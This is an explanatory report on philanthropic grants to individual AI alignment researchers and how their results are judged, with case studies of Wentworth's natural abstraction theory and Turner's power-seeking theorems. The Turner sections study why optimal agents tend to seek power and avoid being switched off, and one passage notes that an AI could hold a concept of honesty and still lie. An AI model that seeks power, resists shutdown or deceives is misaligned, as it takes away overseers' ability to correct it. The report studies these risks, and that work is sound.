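# What individual alignment research grants produced, and how their results have been judged

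## What an individual grant pays for and what can come of it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to tell whether they do. Some of it is mathematics about how any goal-seeking agent would behave, and some is experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities or non-profit organizations.

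Others live on individual grants. A philanthropic fund pays a named person, usually a stipend for some months, and that person works without an employer or an assigned problem. The grantee also takes over chores that an employer would handle. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held a public question session, commenters discussed buying their own health insurance and paying American self-employment tax. Some suggested joining a "virtual research institute", which acts as the formal employer of people who in practice work alone.

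Much of the public record on such grants comes from that same fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body that came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. The total includes grants to organizations and grants for work on pandemics and forecasting, as well as alignment grants to individuals.

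The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, after its managers decided to step back. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates both the closing notice and the launch of a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to the morning of 11 August. The LTFF's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that the managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to start the successor. The new fund still takes applications from individuals and expects to keep most grants below $150,000. Its founders say that most grants will achieve little or nothing, and that an occasional great success has to make up for the rest. Funders call this hits-based giving, and the LTFF worked the same way.

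### From organizations to individuals

The LTFF did not start out funding individuals. In March 2017, its first manager, Nick Beckstead, granted $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organization that offered practical support to researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. He wrote in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) that he knew the founder and trusted him to make it work. Even at that early stage of the fund, he thought he could check in "a year or two from now" to see how helpful the money had been.

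By the summer of 2018 people were complaining publicly about how little the LTFF was doing. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) recounts an exchange from that April, in which someone asked whether the LTFF or its sister fund had paid anything out lately and learned that neither had since January. In August Beckstead granted all of the fund's money at once. The LTFF grants listed in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) total $917,002 and went to four established organizations, with more than half going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. Beckstead referred readers to write-ups by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, for his opinion of each organization. MIRI (2018) already called him the fund's "departing administrator" when it announced its grant.

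The pattern changed gradually after a new team of managers took over. In November 2018 they gave out $95,500, of which $50,000 still went to two non-profits, MIRI and Ought. The rest went to a summer school, a forecasting community and a one-day meeting, which the managers called "new or smaller projects". More than 50 small projects had applied at short notice, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000. By April 2019 the organizations' share had dropped to $250,000 out of $875,150. Of the 21 recipients in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), 18 were named people, a few of them applying on behalf of a group. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) also dates the change to the new team, describing the earlier grants as mostly to established organizations, with uninformative write-ups, and the later ones as more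 numerous, more speculative and more fully explained.

Oliver Habryka, one of the new managers, was candid about his doubts when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was trying to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to have a large impact on its surroundings. Habryka thought this line of work was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems. But he liked how Turner went about research, and he relied on other researchers who were excited about the work. Without them, he said, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not at that size. Anyone who evaluates the grant later has to decide whether to judge it as support for Turner or for his idea.

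The fund then grew quickly. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021) and about $10 million on some 250 grants in 2022 (Zhang, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, 2023). One manager estimated that the staff who handled those 250 grants amounted to about one and a half full-time positions.

### The path of a grant

An applicant describes a project and names a sum. EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases. In its early years the fund accepted applications only in rounds, but in 2021 it began taking them at any time, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021*. The managers sometimes quoted from successful applications but kept rejected ones private, so outsiders can't check whether the fund chose well from the applications it received. The fund occasionally released overall figures. In late 2021 it accepted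 54% of applications, excluding those it rejected at first glance, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund*.

The fund's managers could only recommend grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that handled the legal side, then ran its own checks before paying (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In April 2019, two recommended grants received no money from CEA. One did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor eventually funded it. CEA was still deciding on the other when a private donor funded that one too.

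After making grants, funders published a payout report that gave each recipient's name, the sum, a one-line purpose and often some paragraphs of reasoning. From mid-2021 grantees could opt out of public reports, and two did so in the last months of that year, when the fund made 34 grants. The stated purpose was only loosely binding. Habryka wrote in 2019 that grantees only had to spend the money on their project "in some fashion", within the law. A researcher whose first idea failed early could presumably try another without breaking any promise, and it would be a mistake to judge such a grant less successful because the result did not match the purpose in the report.

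Stipends of the same size paid for very different things. In April 2019, six of the 21 recipients got exactly $30,000. For Turner, it paid for time away from the teaching job that funded his doctorate. Another researcher, in the next round, was to live on $30,000 for about a year and a half. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) also lists $36,982 for a doctoral student at Oxford who already had £15,000 a year and hoped to roughly double it. The amount of a grant is always public, but outsiders often have to guess how many months of research it covers.

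Grantees mostly work unobserved unless they post drafts along the way. The fund's managers disagreed about how healthy this was. Adam Gleave said in the 2020 question session that he thought it was hard for people to do great work independently, and that he wanted to see a compelling case that no organization would be a good home for the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about perverse incentives inside organizations, especially universities. Managers occasionally arranged for someone to monitor the work. For three grants of $30,000 in April 2019, Alex Zhu wrote that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work, but he did not say when or by what standard.

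CEA required every grantee to file a progress report on how they had spent the money. The public usually doesn't see these reports, which is frustrating for outsiders because they are the only document every grantee has to write. Sempere suggested basing regular evaluations on them.

When a grantee asked for a renewal, the Long-Term Future Fund looked closely at what the first grant had produced. Some renewals are public, such as the one in late 2020 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. But the fund never expected most grants to lead to a second one, since many paid for a career change or a single project. The bar was also higher the second time, because the managers were willing to fund work that was likely to fail but did not want to fund it again once it clearly had. A renewal is therefore decent evidence that people who had seen the work thought well of it. An outsider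 can infer almost nothing from the lack of one, since the grantee may have failed, finished, or found a job.

### What can come out

Papers are the easiest results to find. They carry a name and a date, and if a journal or conference accepted them, at least a few other researchers have read them. Forum posts matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because researchers publish working notes on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where others can dispute them in the comments. A search by name finds these too, though they can be anything from theorems to quick, informal thoughts. Grants can also produce code, which anyone can download and check that it runs. When the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research in teams, applied to the fund in 2019, it had produced two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts.

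Grants for learning skills leave much less evidence of what they achieved. In that same round the fund gave one person $10,000 to learn machine learning in order to be ready for safety research sooner, and another $23,000 for a year of "leveling up various technical skills". When such a grant works, it produces a better researcher, but the evidence may appear years later, in a job or in papers that someone else funded and that no reader would connect to the grant.

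Some work also stays private or unfinished. A researcher may show a draft to a few colleagues and never post it, or spend four months finding out why an approach fails and not write it up. Other grants produce nothing, as expected of a fund that deliberately takes risks. These cases look the same from the outside. Sempere could find very little information on six of the 23 grants he rated, and was at first inclined to assume that those grants had failed. He changed his mind after following up on some of them, because a few grantees had results that were unpublished, hard to interpret or hard to find.

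### Output, outcome and impact

A grant may produce a result that anyone can download and still do no good, so it helps to distinguish what the grantee made (the output), who used it (the outcome) and what it changed (the impact).

In a hypothetical example, a fund pays a programmer $40,000 for eight months to build a tool that detects when a language model gives a false account of how it reached an answer. The output is the tool, a paper and two forum posts, which anyone can count in ten minutes. The outcome is that, a year later, two university groups are using the tool in their own experiments, and an AI company has tried it and dropped it because it ran too slowly. The outcome is harder to establish, because an evaluator can find the university groups through the paper's citations but can learn about the company only by emailing the right person.

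Now suppose that one of the university groups uses the tool to find a serious flaw in a model, and the model's developer fixes it before release. How much credit the grant deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Funders call the difference the grant made its counterfactual impact. If another team was three months away from publishing a similar tool, the grant made such a tool available three months earlier. That may matter a great deal if the developer was about to release the model, but not at all if release was a year away. If the programmer would have built the same tool on evenings and weekends, the grant made almost no difference, even though the tool, the paper and the users are all real.

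A grant can also be useful when its project fails. Suppose the tool never works, and the programmer writes two pages on why. A team of five reads them and drops the same plan, which saves it half a year. A hurried reviewer who searched for results would find one short post and no software, and would probably call the grant a disappointment.

Robert Miles's first grant, $39,000 in April 2019, is a real example of the same three layers. Over the next two years he made nine videos, which averaged 107,000 views each, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere called it uncertain and difficult to measure whether those viewers became researchers or donors, or changed anything else. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the grant was not solely responsible for the videos. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, based on the view counts.

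## Natural abstractions, a research agenda that began on a $30,000 grant

A theory is harder to follow from grant to result than a series of videos, because it can take years to find out whether the idea was any good. The work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is a useful first case because individual grants have supported it since late 2019, and three of them were explicitly for the same idea. He wants to know why people sort the world into trees, windows and water bottles rather than in one of many other possible ways, and whether an AI system would sort it the same way. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that it mostly would. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps a few facts about a thing and drops the rest, and he thinks the world itself makes some summaries useful to almost anyone.

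### Six grants and the reasons for them

The LTFF made or arranged the earlier grants. The latest and largest appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a list of recommendations to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

| Date | Amount | Funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | LTFF | A theory of abstraction, developed with real-world systems as a check |
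| April 2021 | $35,000 | LTFF | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Six months of general research |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | LTFF | A year of research on applications of natural abstraction |
| 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF | No published write-up |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support of research led by Wentworth |

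The total is about $753,000, assuming Tallinn followed the last recommendation in full. The $200,000 is the least certain entry. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes only a handful of the fund's 141 grants from those months, leaves the rest to the fund's online database, and does not mention Wentworth.

The first grant came with a two-sentence explanation, in a round when the managers had little time for write-ups. Habryka (2019) reported that Wentworth had proposed research directions at a summer programme run by MIRI, and that researchers there were excited about them. Several alignment researchers had vouched for him. He was also posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where well-regarded researchers discussed them in the comments, and Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant. The decision to give him $30,000 rested mainly on other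 researchers' good opinion of him and had little to do with whether a theory of abstraction was possible.

By the spring of 2021 the fund was much more enthusiastic. Four of its six managers gave the $35,000 grant the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it, according to EA Funds. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, wrote the explanation for the grant. His favourite of Wentworth's posts was "Alignment By Default". "Alignment By Default" argues that there is a real chance a trained AI system would pick up the same concepts humans use, and could turn out aligned without much extra effort. Hubinger thought that understanding abstractions would help researchers work out what goes on inside AI models. He didn't expect the project to change his mind much about whether alignment by default would happen, but he thought its relevance to that question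 showed that Wentworth was working in the right area.

Hubinger would have supported the grant even if he hadn't liked the project. He wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas that other people found unpromising. He also relied on the views of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and considered MIRI researchers a good group to ask about this kind of theory. They probably understand it better than most people, but they belong to the tradition Wentworth was working in. An outsider would have liked to see at least one opinion from someone who doubted that such theory could help with alignment at all.

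The next payment was $50,000 in late 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report lists it first among the grants that Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, thought looked most exciting in advance. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe it as more open-ended than the earlier grants. Hubinger welcomed that change because he considered Wentworth experienced enough to choose his own problems. A private funder paid for the grant because the managers worried that "general research" might include work that a charity could not legally fund.

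The fund had explained its earlier grants, but for the $180,000 grant for 2022 it gave only a stated purpose, in a table that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published in April. The grant was almost five times the average of the 327 in that report. The fund's general approach to pay accounts for at least part of the increase. Habryka wrote in the same report that he had been setting stipends roughly 30% below what a person could earn in industry, because low pay would drive talented people away and high pay would attract applicants who wanted an easy living without supervision.

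The 2025 round used a different process, in which twelve evaluators each estimated how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Software turned these estimates into suggested grants, which Tallinn could adjust. Of Wentworth's $258,000, $108,000 came from the main group of evaluators, $120,000 from a smaller group assigned to a "Freedom Track", and $30,000 from an average of everyone's ratings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had awarded him $200,000 through a faster procedure before the round ended. It published no reasons for individual grants. In the same round, it recommended $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, who co-authored Wentworth's recent theoretical work.

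Wentworth's ideas also influenced the LTFF's grants to other people. In late 2021 it paid $45,000 for someone to spend nine months as his apprentice. Habryka said he knew little about the apprentice, but he considered Wentworth's research among the most promising in the field and wanted more people working on it. Wentworth was also one of seven early mentors at SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers to which the fund gave $316,000 in 2022. In September 2022 the fund gave two people $26,342 to work on what it called a subproblem of "Selection Theorems", Wentworth's name for his attempt to work out what evolution and AI training tend to produce. His recommendation also made one fund manager more excited about a $167,480 grant to a team of four in 2023.

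The early grants did produce this influence, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. A research programme can attract students and money for years because it seems promising.

### From bacteria and markets to water bottles

The 2019 grant was for a theory of abstraction "for embedded agency". An agent is anything that pursues goals, and an embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, as people and robots are. Much of the older mathematics treats agents as if they were outside the world they observe.

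Wentworth came to the subject through biology and finance. In episode 15 of his podcast AXRP, released in 2022, Filan asked him what was still confusing about agents. Wentworth began with *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It tracks the sugar concentration and keeps swimming while the concentration rises. Otherwise it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists understand the cell better by describing it as collecting information and making decisions. But their models are equations about molecules, and they have no method for deriving the cell's goals from those equations.

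His other example was a financial market. According to some well-known theorems, anyone whose trades can't be exploited must act as if maximizing one consistent measure of value. Wentworth found that an ideal market has no such measure, even though it can't be exploited. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might now swap the shares one for one or want two for one, depending on whether the traders who got richer along the way preferred Apple or Google. Wentworth took this as a sign that the theorems relied on a hidden assumption that preferences don't depend on how one arrived at the present situation.

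Before asking what an agent wants, a theorist has to say where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Physics doesn't define that boundary. A bacterium is a region full of molecules, surrounded by more molecules, and treating that region as one thing is an abstraction. Wentworth concluded that a general account of abstraction would be the faster route to a theory of agents, and that the same account should also work for a water bottle. A bottle contains a vast number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

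He described the hypothesis to Filan in three parts. First, many kinds of mind shaped by evolution or training in this world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that humans use. Third, they consist mostly of information that still matters far from its source. His mathematics dealt with the third part.

If the first two parts are right, several problems in alignment get easier. Researchers could expect to find human concepts inside a neural network. They would also have a much shorter list of things that people might value, because people care about things like trees and clothes and almost never about quantum field fluctuations.

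Wentworth's best argument that something like this must be true is based on how small children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But there are so many ways to divide all possible pictures into apples and non-apples that, by his estimate, ruling out the wrong ones by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. So babies must start with strong expectations about what a word could refer to. This is a good argument that human learners share such expectations, but a much weaker one about AI systems, because babies also share a brain design and an evolutionary history, and those could produce the same expectations without the structure of the world playing a part.

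Wentworth himself pointed out another difficulty, which is that a system can behave perfectly while its insides look like noise, for example by encrypting everything that comes in and decrypting it on the way out. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee recognizable concepts. He expected them to emerge anyway because training and evolution favour robust strategies, which still work when the details change a little. That seems plausible, but he hadn't proved it. Filan offered some mild support from machine learning, where a network can memorize random images with random labels but takes longer to do so than with real photographs.

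### What survives at a distance

The telephone theorem is the main result behind the third part of the hypothesis. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line, and the message often changes along the way.

The theorem applies to a small piece of the world surrounded by nested shells. Things inside each shell can affect things outside it only through the shell itself. Statisticians call such a shell a Markov blanket. Our universe has plenty of them because things interact directly only with their neighbours. The shells can extend through time as well as space.

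Now ask how much each shell reveals about the piece in the middle. Write X for the piece, M₁ for the innermost shell, M₂ for the next one, and I(X; M) for the information that a shell M holds about X. Everything that reaches M₂ has to go through M₁ first, so M₂ can't hold more information about X than M₁ does. The same is true of every later shell:

I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ I(X; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

The amount of information that gets through never rises and can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. After that, hardly any information is lost between one shell and the next. Each shell must therefore pass on the remaining information almost perfectly, because anything that lost even a little at every step would eventually be gone.

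For example, if a line of people pass on a yes or a no and each of them gets it wrong 1% of the time, the answer is right only about 57% of the time after 100 people, and after 500 it's practically a coin toss. A message can get through a line of any length only if the error rate falls towards zero along the way.

Gas in a sealed, insulated box is a physical example. The molecules' current positions soon become useless for prediction because collisions scramble them. The total energy stays the same, and for most purposes an engineer needs only the temperature, pressure and volume. The theorem gives a reason why the useful summary is so short.

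The theorem, however, describes the limit as the shells get further out, and doesn't specify whether three metres or three kilometres counts as far away. Filan also asked about a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that shells drawn in different directions could then give different abstractions. More importantly, the theorem doesn't include minds. When Filan asked which agents were supposed to converge on the same abstractions, Wentworth answered that the mathematics didn't explicitly address this yet.

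### Two observers and one coin

Wentworth and Lorell's later work on natural latents gets closer to the question about minds. A latent variable is something people don't observe directly but that explains what they do observe, as a disease explains a set of symptoms. Different observers can invent different latent variables for the same data, and one observer's variables may not make sense to another. A natural latent meets two extra conditions.

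The first condition is mediation. When the observations are divided into parts, those parts must be independent once you know the latent, so you learn nothing more about the others by looking at one. The second condition is redundancy, which means you must still be able to work out the latent after leaving out any one part. If there are only two parts, each must be enough by itself.

Take a coin with an unknown bias, meaning an unknown chance of landing heads. Flip it 1,000 times and split the record into the first 500 flips and the last 500. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. If you already know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing the first half of the record won't help you guess the second half. It satisfies redundancy approximately. For a coin close to fair, the share of heads in 500 flips typically differs from the bias by

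√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022

so either half by itself fixes the bias to about 0.02.

Other descriptions of the same coin fail. The exact number of heads in the first half breaks redundancy, because someone who sees just the second half can only guess it to within about 16 heads. You can usually tell from either half whether the coin favours heads, but that description breaks mediation because it leaves too much out. Even if you know that the coin favours heads, finding 450 heads in the first half should make you expect far more in the second half than finding 260 would.

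Now suppose that two observers, Anna and Ben, have each found a natural latent for this record. Call Anna's L and Ben's M, and pretend for the moment that redundancy holds exactly. It then takes only a few steps to show that L and M must carry the same information:

1. Ben can work out M from the first half alone. He can also work it out from the second half alone, and he gets the same answer.
2. Anna's latent satisfies mediation, so once L is known, the two halves have nothing more to do with each other.
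3. Given L, then, there are two independent quantities, M as calculated from the first half and M as calculated from the second, and they always agree. Independent quantities can only do that if neither of them varies.
4. So once L is known, M has only one possible value. Anna can translate her concept into Ben's.

The same argument works with the names swapped, so Ben can also translate his concept into Anna's. One might think about the coin in percentages and the other in betting odds, but they can't have natural latents about different things.

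For AI, this is a much better result than the telephone theorem because it covers two observers, one of which could be a machine. The argument doesn't depend on what the observers are made of or what they want. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for approximate cases like the real coin, where slightly imperfect redundancy gives a slightly imperfect translation. They also show that, without further assumptions, no looser conditions would guarantee a translation.

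The argument assumes that Anna and Ben make the same predictions about the coin flips and divide the record into the same parts. The first assumption is reasonable for two good observers with plenty of data. The second is harder to justify. A camera records pixels and a microphone records sound pressure, and it isn't obvious that two very different systems would divide the world in matching ways before either had any concepts to do it with.

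There may also be no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are related, but nothing you could determine exactly from either man's height explains the connection. Their shared genes explain much of it, but you can't infer those genes from height. In 1973 the information theorists Peter Gács and János Körner studied how much information can be computed exactly from either of two related sources alone, and found that it is often much less than the total information the sources share. Even in the coin example, the record of flips has to be long. With ten flips, each half of the record gives the bias only to within about 0.22, which is nearly useless.

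The theorem makes the hypothesis more precise but doesn't settle it. Researchers still have to show that things people care about, such as trees or honesty, are close to being natural latents of the data an AI system learns from, and that training leads the system to use them.

### The 2023 review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most thorough outside assessment, *Natural Abstractions*, in spring 2023. Wentworth had spread his ideas over many forum posts, often with informal arguments, so the reviewers first had to work out what he was claiming. They treated separately the idea that the world allows good short summaries, the idea that most minds learn the same ones, and Wentworth's mathematical description of what those summaries are.

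"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" gives careful proofs of several of Wentworth's mathematical results, including the telephone theorem, so readers can check each step. The proofs cover only the mathematical description of abstractions. The reviewers found no theorem for the claim that matters most for alignment, that different minds converge on the same abstractions, and Wentworth had conceded this to Filan the year before. The reviewers also pointed out that the theorems rely on infinite limits, while people and machines form their concepts from limited data in a finite world.

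The reviewers also criticized the method. They wanted more precision, more use of existing academic work, and above all more experiments. The lack of experiments is the most serious criticism, because the first grant, made more than three years earlier, was supposed to use real systems for "a tight feedback loop". One obvious experiment is close to what the LTFF thought it was funding in 2021. Researchers would build a small simulated world, calculate which information survives at a distance, train several different networks on the simulation, and look for that information inside them. If the networks used something else, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

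The objection about infinite limits has been answered best. Natural latents work with any finite number of observations, and the 2025 results cover approximate cases. The gap between the theorems and actual minds has narrowed, because there is now a proof that two observers who both use natural latents can understand each other. There is still no proof that observers would use natural latents.

The reviewers also doubted how much even a finished theory would help with alignment. Their doubt was reasonable, because an AI system could have exactly the human concept of honesty, stored where researchers can find it, and still lie when lying serves its goals. Shared concepts would make it easier to say what we want from such a system and to check what it is planning, but researchers would still have to get it to want the right things.

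Chan later became a part-time guest manager at the LTFF and co-wrote its report for the period of the 2023 grant. It is unclear from the report whether he took part in the decision to make that grant, but at least one person at the fund knew the agenda's weak points in detail.

### Do trained networks agree?

Some of the best evidence on the first two parts of the hypothesis comes from researchers who were not testing Wentworth's theory. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues compared how different neural networks represent the same material. They checked whether two networks treat the same items as similar, for example whether both place a picture of a harbour close to a picture of a beach. They also compared image models with language models trained only on text, by giving the image model a picture and the language model its caption.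 The more capable language models tended to agree better with the image models.

That is roughly what Wentworth would predict. There is no obvious reason for a network trained only on text to organize its material as an image network does, unless both reflect something about the world. But the best scores between language and image models were only around 0.16, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

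Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues got a more striking result from text alone in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Many language systems turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, each in its own way. The team learned to translate one system's numbers into another's without having any sentence's numbers from both. This could work only if the two sets of numbers had a similar overall shape.

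All the networks in both studies learned from text and captions that people wrote or pictures that people chose to take. They might well have picked up human categories from this material, even if those categories have no special status in nature. Many of the networks also have similar designs, which could be another reason they share concepts. For alignment, the source of the shared concepts may not matter much as long as AI systems keep learning from human data, because the concepts are useful either way. It matters more for systems that learn mainly by acting in the world, which these experiments don't cover.

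Neither team calculated a natural latent or measured which information survives at a distance. Their results make it more likely that different networks form similar concepts, but are not evidence for or against Wentworth's explanation of why.

### What each grant was for, and what followed

The 2019 grant looks most successful when judged by its own description. It funded work on a theory of abstraction, and within three years there was one, with a central theorem that other researchers could check and prove rigorously. There is less evidence of the promised feedback from real systems. Studying bacteria and markets led Wentworth to his questions and usefully exposed a hidden assumption in older theorems, but it did much less to test his answers.

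The $35,000 grant in 2021 was for tools to test the hypothesis, and its known results differ more from its stated purpose than those of the other grants. When Filan asked Wentworth about the state of the hypothesis in 2022, he described theorems. Four managers had given the grant their top score largely because of who was applying, and Hubinger had written that he would have backed Wentworth on almost any topic. The grant succeeded by that standard, though it might have disappointed a fund that wanted an experiment.

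The $50,000 had no specific aim, so its results can't be judged against one. The $180,000 was for applications of natural abstraction, but the most important work that followed was again theoretical. Natural latents clearly improve on what came before, and they may well be what applications need first. Still, a donor who had read only the table in the payout report would have expected something closer to a working method for looking inside a neural network. The $200,000 has no published aim and the $258,000 went to general support, so the 2025 paper could have resulted from either or neither.

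These grants are hard to call a failure. For about what an AI company pays one experienced engineer over a year or two, several funders got a body of theory that a hostile reader can check line by line, and Wentworth taught a number of younger researchers. If the theory turns out to be right, the first $30,000 may have been worth more than the rest of its round combined. But the hypothesis is about real minds, and the fund already wanted to see it tested in 2021. Wentworth's funders would now learn more from a convincing test on a trained network, even if the result went against his hypothesis, than from another theorem.

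## Two other bodies of theory: power-seeking theorems and the learning-theoretic agenda

Wentworth is still building on the theory that his first grant funded. Alex Turner, the doctoral student who received $30,000 from the LTFF in spring 2019, published a peer-reviewed theorem at a leading conference and later decided that it hardly mattered for alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 in November 2020, works on a theory so technical that the manager who recommended her grant admitted he had not fully understood it.

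### From limiting impact to measuring power

Turner, a third-year doctoral student at Oregon State University, asked for one or more trimesters of funding. EA Funds quoted part of his application, which described attainable utility preservation, a method he had designed the previous summer. He wanted an AI system that makes paperclips to stop after a few thousand instead of turning everything within reach into paperclips. His method compares how well the system could pursue a range of other goals before and after each action, and penalizes actions that change this ability a lot.

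He planned to produce publishable thesis material and to think about mild optimization and corrigibility. A mild optimizer pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off.

Turner had posted reviews of the textbooks from which he learned much of the relevant mathematics, and had already collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka had doubts about impact measures, but Turner's record helped persuade him. Habryka wrote that without other researchers' support for the idea, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches.

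If power is the ability to achieve many different goals, then the method, which penalizes changes to that ability, largely penalizes gaining power. This soon led Turner to ask whether an AI system would try to gain power in the first place. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had conjectured that very capable systems would, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Others thought such stories projected human instincts onto machines. In a public debate in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador guessed that there was practically no scenario in which killing everyone would be an AI system's best strategy.

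Both sides argued mostly from intuition. An earlier formal model had supported Omohundro, but only under the assumption that the system's goals depended on resources. Turner wanted a proof without that assumption.

### A toy world with candy in it

He worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is whatever is on the screen, and the actions are the moves the player can make. What happens next depends only on the current screen, the chosen move and possibly chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. With γ = ½, a reward next turn is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward in two turns is worth a quarter as much. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy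 collects the most discounted reward.

Turner explained his idea with a much smaller game in the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The agent first chooses between going to *candy* and going to *wait*. *Candy* is an end state, where the agent stays forever and collects the same reward every turn. From *wait*, it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*, which are also end states.

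To measure power, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, on average, over many reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

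Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). An agent at *candy* has no choices left, so its power is ½. At *wait*, an agent that cares almost entirely about the long run can pick the better of two end states, so its power is ⅔. At the start it can still reach all three end states, and its power is ¾. Going to *wait* therefore keeps more power than going to *candy*.

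An optimal agent with such a long view cares only about which end state has the highest reward. Candy, chocolate and hug can be ranked in six ways, all equally likely. Each comes first in two of the rankings, so waiting is the right move in four of the six. This holds whether or not the agent likes having options, because waiting leads to two of the three end states.

The preference for waiting disappears if the agent cares only about the next turn. It then compares the reward for *candy* with the reward for *wait* itself, and each is higher half the time. But in bigger worlds, the effect on a patient agent can be much stronger. Turner gives a position in tic-tac-toe where five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five other final positions open. With random rewards for the ten final positions, the sixth move is best half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. If one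 end state out of a hundred represents being switched off, only 1% of such reward functions make it the best one.

### The theorem

Developers don't give AI systems random rewards, so the argument should not depend on them. Turner's later versions of the proof start from any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward.

If candy is worth 10, chocolate 4 and a hug 1, a patient agent takes the candy. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes it wait instead. Every reward function that favours candy has a partner like this that favours waiting, and no two of them share a partner. So at least as many of the shuffled versions favour waiting as favour candy, whatever the three numbers are. Here, four of the six shuffles favour waiting, the same two thirds as before.

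The main theorem generalizes this to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Let D and D′ be two sets of ways in which the agent could spend the rest of time, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, which means that swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into part of D. Suppose also that none of the states in D or D′ play a part in the agent's other worthwhile long-run options. Then for every reward function R:

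(shuffles of R that make only D optimal) ≥ (shuffles of R that make only D′ optimal)

The reverse statement fails if D includes an extra option that could be best for some goal. In the candy game, D is chocolate and hug, and D′ is candy. In Pac-Man, D′ is the "game over" screen and D is everything the player can do while alive, so most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the real score, make it optimal to avoid the ghosts.

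This is less circular than it may sound, because an optimal agent doesn't always go where it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a junction with access to three end states, and the other leads more directly to two of those three. The junction offers more power (¾ against ⅔), but the direct path is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the junction is a detour for any agent whose reward is highest in one of the two end states that both paths reach.

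### Who else paid

Turner and colleagues published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to its acknowledgements, Turner was supported by the LTFF and by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had itself received an LTFF grant in 2017. The Center for Human-Compatible AI supported Turner and two of his co-authors, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. The National Science Foundation supported Prasad Tadepalli. Logan Smith, the remaining author, wrote code that calculated power in small worlds, so Turner didn't have to do many integrals by hand.

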